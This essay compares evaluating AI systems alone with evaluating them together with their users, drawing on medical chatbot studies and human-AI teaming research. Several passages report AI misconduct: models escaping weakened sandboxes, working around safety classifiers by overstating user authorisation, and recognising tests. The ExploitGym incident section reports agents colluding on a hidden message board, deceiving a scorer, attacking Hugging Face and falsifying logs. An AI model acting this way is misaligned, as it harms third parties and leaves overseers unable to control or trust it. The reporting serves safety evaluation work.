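# Whether AI Should Be Assessed Alone or Together with the People Who Use It

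## What can be assessed: the machine, the person with the machine, or the organisation

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how well it does it and what harm may result. Evaluators may test the system by itself, watch people do a task with its help, or study the organisation in which those people work. These approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system, and researchers, developers and regulators disagree about how much weight to give each.

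One example is ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance directly to the public. The next month, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes as the first independent evaluation of its safety. They gave the chatbot 60 patient scenarios to test its triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. It under-triaged 52% of the clear emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. For a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but the lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, said it struggled when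 the danger was not immediately obvious.

The 52% figure measures only the model's advice on symptoms a clinician has written down, with no patient taking part. A real patient may leave out the symptom that matters or misread the answer, which would make the patient and model together less safe than the model alone. She may also feel so ill that she calls an ambulance whatever the chatbot advises, which would make them safer. The 60 scenarios cannot show which effect is larger. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) places the main weakness in the exchange between patient and model. A 2026 trial lends this view some support. According to Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide*, chatbots identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone, and in fewer than 34.5% when ordinary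 people used them.

Chatbot advice that is harmless to one patient can still damage the health service. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* points out that too much caution puts the local health system under more pressure. An emergency department full of people who didn't need to come has less time for those who did. Too little contact with the health service is also a risk. In a King's College London survey cited by Qazinform, 15% of UK adults had turned to AI for health advice rather than to a doctor or other service. Of those who had asked chatbots for such advice, 21% said that something in the answers had put them off getting professional help. The harm depends partly on how soon those people could have seen a doctor, which no test of the chatbot measures.

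An assessment at this level differs from a set of written scenarios. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study in which researchers at Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tried a medical chatbot called AMIE in a working primary-care practice. Patients who had already booked an urgent appointment first talked to AMIE, which took their history, offered possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the clinician. Other clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in. Across the 98 patients in the analysis, they never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they flagged one hallucination (a statement that the model had made up) and clarified clinical points in five cases. The result is encouraging, but the study was small. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The figures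 also apply to the whole arrangement, in which every patient had an appointment to go to and a clinician watching, so a practice that dropped either safeguard could not rely on them.

English health regulation already divides responsibility along similar lines. A safety standard called DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage the product's clinical risks. A companion standard, DCB0160, places a separate duty on the hospital or practice that uses the product. Both date from 2009, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* cites their inadequate coverage of AI risks as one reason for revising them.

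### Standalone and joint evaluation

A standalone evaluation tests the machine with no human participant in the task. The 60 scenarios are one example. Another is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A benchmark is still standalone when its makers publish human experts' scores for comparison, because the experts work separately from the machine. A test in which a second model plays the patient (a simulated user) is also standalone, however lifelike the conversation.

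In a joint evaluation, real people do the task with the machine and the evaluator scores the combined result. This tests a joint human-machine system, meaning one or more people and one or more machines that work on the same task, treated as one unit. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use nearly the same definition for what they call human–AI team evaluation, and they add that it is used to answer a different question from a standalone test. A developer can find out without patients whether a new model has improved at diagnosis, but a clinic has to involve patients to find out whether they will make better decisions.

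Medical-device regulators have accepted the distinction in principle. In 2021 the US, Canadian and UK authorities issued *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles*, which emphasised the performance of the "Human-AI team" wherever a model has a human in the loop. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum went a little further in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), whose seventh principle extends the assessment to the intended setting and the clinical workflow, and includes overreliance and user error among the things to consider. The document gives no test procedure or pass mark, so manufacturers still have to decide how to meet its principles.

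### Three scores, augmentation and synergy

To interpret the joint score of a person working with a machine, an evaluator also needs to know how each performs alone on the same task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these three scores to define two standards of success. The pair achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy, which some researchers call "complementarity", if it does better than either the person or the machine alone.

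In an invented case, a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients. She gets 60 right alone, the machine gets 80 right alone, and she gets 75 right with the machine. This is augmentation because 75 is more than 60, but it is not synergy because 75 is less than 80. An evaluator who had only the doctor's two scores would correctly report that the machine helps her, but would miss that the machine does better without her.

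*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) puts the same definitions in terms of probability. Let X be the truth about a case, H the person's own judgement, A the machine's output and F the final decision. Augmentation means that the final decision is right more often than the person's own judgement, or Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X). Synergy also requires the final decision to be right more often than the machine's output, or Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

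Their approach of following each case from the two separate judgements to the final one also explains how a pair can score 75. Suppose the doctor and the machine are both right on 50 of the 100 patients and both wrong on 10. If she keeps the shared answer whenever they agree, those cases contribute 50 correct decisions. They disagree on the remaining 40, where the machine is right 30 times and the doctor 10 times. Suppose she accepts the machine's answer in 20 of the 30 cases where it is right, and keeps her own in 5 of the 10 where it is wrong. The total is 50 + 20 + 5 = 75. If she had copied the machine every time, she would have scored 80. For synergy, she must decide more than 30 of the 40 disagreements correctly. Deciding all 40 correctly would give a score of 90.

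The outcome therefore depends on how well she can tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the example, she gets ten cases wrong by overruling the machine when it was right and five by accepting its answer when it was wrong. The second kind of error is typical of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

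Both outcomes occur in real experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss work by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface, the pool of participants and the machine's accuracy the same across different tasks. The first row of the table is the invented example, and the other two give the percentages of correct answers from Cabrera and colleagues' work.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Both together | Result |
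|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diagnosis task | 60 | 80 | 75 | Augmentation, no synergy |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | Augmentation, no synergy |
| Classifying bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | Augmentation and synergy |

The machine scored 73% on both real tasks, so testing it alone could not have distinguished the two. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine on it, but two tasks are not enough to establish this.

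Which standard matters depends on the choice being made. Where the law or professional ethics requires a doctor to decide, augmentation is the useful measure, because the machine will not be working alone. Where full automation is a real option, augmentation is much less informative. If the machine is more accurate than the people using it, they can improve simply by following its advice, and then, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes, it is unclear why a person should be involved at all. For tasks that neither can do alone, the comparison does not apply.

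The machine's own score is usually missing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people who work with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Only 171 of those effects, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone. The rest can show augmentation, but not whether there is synergy.

### Two senses of "value"

When a hospital manager asks about the value of a chatbot, she may want to know how many appointments it saves. "Benefit" is a clearer word for this practical good. When a patient asks whether a chatbot respects her values, she may be thinking of her wish to stay out of hospital even at some risk. Values in this sense are what people hold to be good or right. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) similarly distinguish value as what ought to be promoted in the world, such as justice,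 care or autonomy, from the instrumental value that sets the price of goods.

A single test can involve both measurement and a value judgement. To grade triage advice, assessors measure benefit and harm by counting the emergencies caught and the unnecessary trips to hospital. Someone also has to judge how many unnecessary trips are acceptable to catch one more emergency, and a developer, a patient and a hospital might each choose a different number.

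Value transfer is the passing of values from people to a machine, or from a machine to people. The first direction has had most of the attention. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in a passage Gabriel and Ghazavi quote, that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Designers can write purposes in as rules, or use value learning, in which the machine infers what people want or consider good from their behaviour, choices or feedback.

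Values would transfer in the other direction, from AI to user, if, say, regular users of a health chatbot came to care more about avoiding risk because its answers always put safety first. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) write that machines may shape the development of human values as well as act on them. Evaluators often ask users whether they are satisfied with a system, but if the system has changed what satisfies them, their approval is weaker evidence that it serves them well.

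### Why machine learning tests the machine alone

Standalone tests became the norm in machine learning partly by convention. Kulveit and colleagues note that researchers in the field typically count a problem as solved when the best system, working without help, surpasses a human baseline. Another reason is that standalone tests take less time and effort. A benchmark can run overnight on every new version of a model, whereas a study with people needs ethics approval, recruitment and weeks of work. People also differ in skill and motivation, so a second team that repeats the study may get a different result.

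Other disciplines have long studied people and machines together. Human-factors engineers, who fit equipment such as cockpits and control rooms to the people who operate it, treat the operator as part of the system. Kulveit and colleagues cite Lee and See's paper on trust in automation, published in *Human Factors* in 2004, for their measure of appropriate reliance. The neighbouring field of human-computer interaction has tested measures of trust and mental effort, but these rely on questionnaires, trained observers or participants who think aloud. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such methods can scale to a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries.

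### The positions and what divides them

Some people would assess the machine alone, arguing that its capabilities and tendencies are the source of the risk and that only cheap, repeatable tests can keep pace with new models. Others would assess the person and the machine together, arguing that benefit and harm arise in use, so a score without a user leaves out part of the cause. A third group would assess the organisation, or the society beyond it, arguing that the same person with the same machine may be safe in one workplace and dangerous in another. Weidinger and colleagues build this concern into a framework of three layers. These positions differ mainly in emphasis. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, argue for joint tests but would keep standalone ones for basic screening.

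Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence could help answer. One is whether a machine can acquire human values reliably enough to act well without a person involved. Another is whether machines change their users' values, since a joint test that relies on the user's judgement assumes that this judgement stays the same. A third is how well standalone scores predict what people achieve with a machine. If they predicted it closely, most joint tests would take a lot of extra work to learn the same thing. And if the person no longer affects the result, or makes it worse, a joint test may give a reason to remove the person.

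## The case for assessing the machine alone

Much of the case for testing an AI model by itself concerns its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in a given situation, as distinct from its capabilities, meaning what it can do. Many models now work as agents, which receive a task and then run commands and use software for hours with no person taking part. A model that tends to break rules to finish its task can cause harm even if the user makes no mistake and has no bad intentions. Assessing the model and user together adds little here, because there is no human contribution to score.

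Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests for this tendency directly. It gives a model tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the test has more than 1,800 scenarios, and a model can solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026, in 3.1%. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model makes such attempts. A human supervisor might have stopped some of them, but the result would then have depended on the supervisor as well.

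A joint test also needs particular people, and nobody can list all the users of a general-purpose model. The clinic that tried AMIE knew who its patients were. A general chatbot may serve students, nurses and fraudsters, and the fraudsters will not volunteer for a study. Because they all use the same model, evaluators can test how it responds to the worst requests they can think of without knowing who might make them.

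Anthropic partly follows this reasoning in its system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable has extra safeguards for the general public, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted organisations. Evaluators used Mythos to measure the underlying model and Fable to test what the public would encounter. A "helpful-only" version with no safeguards approximates what a user would have after defeating them all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, a weakness that a test of the finished product might have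 hidden.

Kulveit and colleagues object that tests for dangerous capabilities assess a human–AI team, because the danger lies in what a malicious person could do with the model. Anthropic's thresholds partly support this objection. Its "CB-1" level applies to a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the definition includes a person. Its evaluators also recruit people. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the November card's finding that 13 of 16 participants in an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Simulated people are sometimes a poor substitute. When a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation, Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the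 targets of the influence campaign were simulated. The impossibility of listing all users therefore supports testing dispositions alone better than it supports testing misuse alone.

Standalone tests also fit better into the short gaps between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July. The cards for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September and the card for Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on 9 November. The three weeks between the September releases leave very little time for a trial with participants. Developers can run automated tests even on unfinished versions, and can compare scores across versions if the scenarios stay the same.

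Even researchers who want more joint tests accept much of this. Kulveit and colleagues would keep basic screening standalone, use surrogates for human participants while a design is still changing, and use real participants for systems close to deployment. They add that autonomous driving "absolutely needs" robust standalone evaluation. Their scheme saves money in a laboratory that builds many models and releases few. But at Anthropic's recent pace, some model is nearly always close to deployment, so the slow and expensive tests with real participants would be needed every few weeks.

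The remaining argument is that a developer can retrain a model but not its users. A change to the model reaches everyone who uses the new version, whereas a warning reaches only the people who read it. To find out what needs changing, Anthropic reviews material from training as well as the finished model's behaviour, and its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on lying and "reward hacking", in which a model gets the reward for a task without properly doing it. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test suggests that a developer can reduce a bad tendency from one version to the next, though it doesn't show what caused the tendency or which change reduced it.

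### How a developer assesses a model's values

Anthropic has written a constitution that describes the values it wants Claude to have, and the later stages of training aim to make the model behave accordingly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An assessor can turn a request like this into a test by comparing the model's behavior in situations that look like tests with its behavior in situations that don't.

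Most of the checking happens in an automated behavioural audit, which consists of thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it the company's most comprehensive test of alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. According to the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the audit looks for cooperation with misuse, unjustified refusals to cooperate, misleading statements to users, and worrying actions taken on the model's own initiative. By September Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

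Some of the scoring uses evidence from inside the model. According to cheema, an investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, which give readings of the model's internal states. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a particular state, such as treating the situation as a test. A score of 1 means the state is absent, and a score of 6 or more means the readings connect it to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score 6 or more.

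Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A developer can act on findings this specific, but a single grade for "values" would hide them.

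Besides running simulations, Anthropic monitored the model in use inside the company and found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Because this evidence comes from real work with users, it is not strictly a standalone evaluation. The low rate is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring catches such cases, and the same card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

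### What a verdict of "low" risk means

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations left the company less certain. It kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 and then for Mythos 5.2.

This claim is narrower than saying the model has good values. It concerns catastrophes, so it can be true of a model that falls short of its constitution in smaller ways. Mythos 5.1, for example, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

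The rating also depends on more than the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports it with eight claims. Some are about the models, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims are that the company would probably contain the harm if a model did misbehave, using measures such as monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. If those controls failed, the risk could rise with no change in the model.

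For each new model, Anthropic explains how it changes the earlier claims. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, but worries that this format encourages the company to dismiss one small change after another and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible. The concern is reasonable, since in the November card Anthropic acknowledges stronger covert capabilities and treats several supporting claims as weaker, yet still calls the risk low.

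A harder problem for standalone tests is that models increasingly recognise them. In the audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness of being in a test, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Mythos 5.2 may have stayed inside the sandbox more often because training improved its dispositions or because it more often suspected a test, and the 3.1% figure is consistent with either explanation. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic concedes such suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and says it also draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability research.

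### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI is the best recent evidence that a model's dispositions can do damage with no user involved. On 8 July 2026 the company began running tens of thousands of agents from several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

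OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found signs of other agents and set up an unauthorised message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many of them worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer. On 11 July some of this work turned into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

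The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing the answers seemed to be a lesser motive. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Others looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Much of this effort went into getting past a check on how each agent had reached its answer, although, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

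No person took part in the task, and nobody asked for an attack on another company. A trial of how well security engineers work with the same model would have been unlikely to produce this behaviour, because it arose when large numbers of agents ran unattended for days. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

METR's account has limits, most of which METR states. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise. The totals are estimates, but the main finding would be the same whether there were 650 attackers or 750.

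### The model or the set-up

The obvious objection is that much more than the model went wrong. OpenAI gave agents tasks that they could not complete, ran them with reduced safeguards and connected them to shared infrastructure that did not keep them apart. It also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the advisory firm IANS, finds significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the same model in a public product might have done far less damage, and a score for the model alone would not show the difference. Under system-safety theory, which looks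 for the causes of accidents in a whole system of controls, these failures around the model would matter most.

Supporters of standalone tests face a further difficulty, because the attack took place during one. The evaluators were measuring a capability, and the test harmed an outside company. Evidence about a model also protects people only if those who hold it act on it, and the disposition was not new. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the technical report, dates the behaviour in OpenAI's research environment to May, more than two months earlier.

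Those who would assess the model alone reply that a better-disposed model would not have attacked. Poor isolation gave the agents an opportunity, but they could have declined it. An employee who receives an impossible assignment and finds a colleague's office unlocked can still report that the assignment is impossible. Anthropic's sandbox test offers some evidence for this view, since every model faced a deliberately weakened environment and escape rates still ranged from 3.1% to 39%. Unless test awareness explains the gap, most of it must come from differences between the models. OpenAI accepted part of the argument. According to CyberScoop, it concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Its plan of action includes changes to training and new alignment audits, as well as stronger infrastructure and monitoring.

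The objection and the reply are compatible. The attack required agents that were willing to carry it out and a set-up that let them, and OpenAI might have prevented it by correcting either. At this scale, good dispositions alone would have to be very reliable. If 3.1% of 10,000 agents left their sandboxes, that would still be 310 agents, and in July the discoveries of a few quickly reached hundreds of others. Containment alone would have to keep working as models get better at evading it. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1's skill at controlling the contents of its written reasoning as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As this skill grows, safety depends more on what a model does when monitoring fails, and developers have to test the model to find that out.

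It is less certain that they can then correct what they find. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR's own work at OpenAI did not cover the company's planned fixes, so it provides no independent check that retraining will remove the behaviour.

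## The case for assessing the person and the machine together

No person took part in the ExploitGym run, but many other AI systems advise a person who then makes the decision. In the early 1980s, engineers were already arguing that the person and the machine should be assessed as one system.

### Joint cognitive systems

The argument comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed in 1983. Their original paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), defines a cognitive system as one that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and adjust its actions. People are cognitive systems, some machines may be, and a person and a machine can together form a joint cognitive system. Hollnagel and Woods observed that operators have a mental model of the machine and that the machine's design contains assumptions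 about the operator. For example, a triage chatbot that works only if patients mention every important symptom is designed on a poor assumption about patients, however good its medical knowledge.

Two years later, Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* examined the expert systems of the time, which asked a user for data and returned a diagnosis or other solution. Developers judged such a program by whether its solutions were usually correct. Woods pointed out that a person was still involved, because the developers had left the user to collect data for the machine and catch its bad answers. Researchers knew very little about how well people catch bad answers.

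Woods also saw a conflict between responsibility and authority. The user is responsible for the outcome, but in practice can only accept or reject what the machine proposes. Some users will reject everything, while others will stop deciding for themselves because the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer would be too serious for them. Even an expert who is willing to step in may find it hard to do so. Woods quotes a description of circuit designers whose program does most of a layout but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to connect them doesn't know why the program put things where it did, so he has to think through the whole problem again.

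For these reasons Woods wanted engineers to design and evaluate the person and the machine as one system, and to call it effective only if it did better than either could alone. Researchers now call that standard synergy. He warned that a badly arranged pair might do worse than the machine by itself, as later happened with the fake hotel reviews.

The arrangement matters partly because a second worker who does the same thing as the first may add little. People who diagnose faults often settle on an early explanation and stop looking for others. Woods asked whether a machine that offers its own answer would widen their search or narrow it further. A machine that pointed out data they had overlooked might help more, even if it never gave a diagnosis. His article relies more on analysis and examples than on experiments, and much of it poses questions for others to test.

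### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) make a similar case in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, a paper presented at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They want researchers to make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. For a simple version, they suggest having many people do a writing or coding task with different models and comparing the outcomes.

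The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, criticizes tests without people on three grounds. Strong models soon score so highly on exam-style questions that the results no longer distinguish between them. Such tests are also poor at measuring qualities that matter only to a user, such as whether she can check an answer or ask a useful follow-up question. And they reward systems that replace people over systems that help them.

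The page uses a formula from economics to describe what a centaur evaluation measures. For each model, Y = f(K, L), where Y is performance on the task, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. The person alone scores f(0, L), the machine alone f(K, 0) and the pair f(K, L), so the formula contains the three scores needed to judge augmentation and synergy. An evaluator can also use it to estimate how much Y changes with one more minute of human time. A clinic could use that estimate to decide whether a doctor should spend two minutes or ten on each of the machine's suggestions. This is still a proposal, and the page describes the project's own evaluations as in preparation.

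The coding benchmark *CentaurEval* (2025) shows one difficulty in assessing people and machines together. It aims for tasks that require collaboration, so it uses problems that coding agents could rarely solve alone and that people could solve only inefficiently by hand. This is a sensible way to study collaboration, but the selection favours the pair from the start, so a good joint score cannot show how common such tasks are in ordinary programming. The tasks also stop qualifying once agents learn to solve them alone.

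Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in many systems researchers call "human in the loop", the human is in control and the AI gives support. "AI in the loop" would therefore be more accurate. They also argue that evaluators of these systems still tend to focus on what the machine does.

In a paper that appeared at ICML a year after Haupt and Brynjolfsson's, Kulveit and colleagues call the habit of testing AI alone against people alone the "Replacement Paradigm". They make much of the same economic argument and add that joint tests would reward abilities that most benchmarks ignore, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty, adapting to what the user already knows and helping her learn. When a test is a fixed list of questions with known answers, a model gets no credit for asking a good question.

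Chen and Chan studied language models in creative work. Non-experts came closer to the quality of experts when the model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the main draft, because they stayed too close to its text. Testing the model's writing alone could not have shown which arrangement suited which writers.

### Why two separate scores do not fix the joint score

A developer might hope to avoid the expense of a joint test by testing the person and the machine separately and combining the results. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) shows what this would involve, using a laboratory example. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which judged current models unsafe for laboratory use because none identified more than 70% of hazards. In Radpour's view, that conclusion treats the machine as the only safeguard, when a researcher is also looking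 for hazards.

Suppose a researcher misses 20 of 100 hazards and a machine misses 30 of the same 100. If their errors are independent, the machine misses 30% of the 20 that the researcher missed, so they both miss the same six. Radpour uses this figure to argue that a mediocre machine can still make a laboratory much safer.

The two scores are also consistent with very different combined results. The machine might catch all 20 of the hazards that the researcher misses, in which case the pair misses none. But if those 20 are all among the 30 that the machine misses, the pair still misses 20 and the machine adds nothing. The share of hazards that both miss is the person's miss rate multiplied by the machine's miss rate *on the hazards that the person missed*. The machine's overall score does not give that second rate.

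Radpour expects little overlap between the hazards a researcher misses and those a model misses, because a model does not get tired or grow used to danger. That is plausible for lapses of attention but less convincing for hazards that are hard to recognise, such as static electricity building up in unfamiliar equipment, since a model trained on what people have written may have the same gaps in knowledge as the researcher. Radpour has no measurements of the overlap. All the paper's projections assume that the researcher and the model miss hazards independently, including one for a tired researcher who finds only half the hazards alone and misses 15% with the model's help.

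Even the range from 0 to 20 generously assumes that the researcher heeds every correct warning, that false alarms do no harm, and that she looks as carefully as she did before she had the machine. If she relaxes and misses 40 hazards herself, then with independent errors the pair would miss 12, twice the original estimate. If she stops looking altogether, the pair misses 30, more than she missed alone. Radpour acknowledges this risk and calls uncritical deference to wrong outputs the most dangerous case.

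Evaluators can use separate tests to count the hazards that both the researcher and the machine miss, as long as they give both the same hazards and compare the results one by one. They need a joint test to find out whether the researcher acts on the machine's warnings and keeps looking for hazards herself.

### Why the most accurate machine may not be the best teammate

A developer who wants to help a person also has to decide which machine to build. Suppose machine A is right in 90% of cases and gives no sign of when it is wrong. Machine B is always right in a recognisable 70% of cases and right in half of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 85%, so a standalone benchmark would rank A first.

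A person who is right in 80% of the cases that B finds difficult could work with either machine. With B, she accepts its answer in the recognisable 70% of cases and handles the other 30% herself, so the pair gets 70 + 24 = 94 of 100 cases right. With A, she doesn't know which answers to distrust, so she can do no better than accept them all and score 90. She therefore gets better results with B, even though A is more accurate alone.

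This result depends on her skill and on how easily she can recognise the difficult cases. The team with B beats A only if she answers more than two thirds of those cases correctly. Each time she mistakes one for an easy case and accepts B's answer, the team loses 0.3 correct answers on average, so B's advantage disappears once she has done this in 14 of the 30. The example also assumes that her own knowledge doesn't help her spot A's errors. If it did, she could sometimes correct A and score more than 90.

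Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied the same problem with a mathematical model of the person. She sees the machine's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving the case herself costs λ points of effort. If she is right with probability a, solving earns her a − (1 − a)β − λ on average. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)β. She therefore does best to accept whenever

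p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

In the main experiments a was 1, β was 1 and λ was 0.5, so the user accepted the machine's answers when its confidence was at least 75%. She ignored answers below that level, and their accuracy made no difference to the team. Standard training still optimises the machine's predictions on those cases. Bansal and colleagues trained it to maximise the team's expected score, so it could become less accurate on cases where she would ignore it if that improved the answers she would accept.

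Bansal and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on two artificial datasets and four real ones, of which two covered credit, one reoffending and one deaths in hospital. They used a simple linear classifier and a small neural network on each dataset, for 12 comparisons in all. The new training raised the team's expected score in ten of them. But the points the team actually earned rose in only three of the 12, all on artificial data, and fell in every comparison on real data. The two measures can diverge because the expected score also rises when the machine becomes more confident in an answer that was already right, which changes no decision.

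The positive result is clearest on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the problem, where the linear classifier's accuracy fell from about 86% to 69% while the points earned per case rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The researchers also simplified the real datasets and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier that earned the most points. It beat the conventionally trained classifier on two of the four datasets, by less than 0.01 points per case. The work therefore shows that the most accurate machine is not always the best teammate, but gives little reason to think the difference is usually large.

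No real people took part, and the simulated person was unusually sensible. She trusted the machine's stated confidence completely and always chose the option with the higher expected score. Bansal and colleagues call for studies with real people and warn that trusting every confident answer could be dangerous in practice. Kulveit and colleagues cite the paper as showing that people struggle to predict very complex models, but the paper describes a different problem. The simulated person reads the machine perfectly, and the machine's accuracy is wasted on cases she would have solved herself.

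Counting the person's effort also changes which system is better in the invented example. With the payoffs that Bansal and colleagues used, A earns 90 points for its correct answers and loses 10 for its errors, a total of 80. The team with B earns 94, loses 6 for errors, and loses another 15 for the person's effort on the 30 cases she solves, which leaves 73. B's team makes better decisions, but A is the better choice unless the deduction for her effort is less than about 0.27 points a case. A hospital might choose B if it cares mainly about avoiding errors, or A if it is short of doctors.

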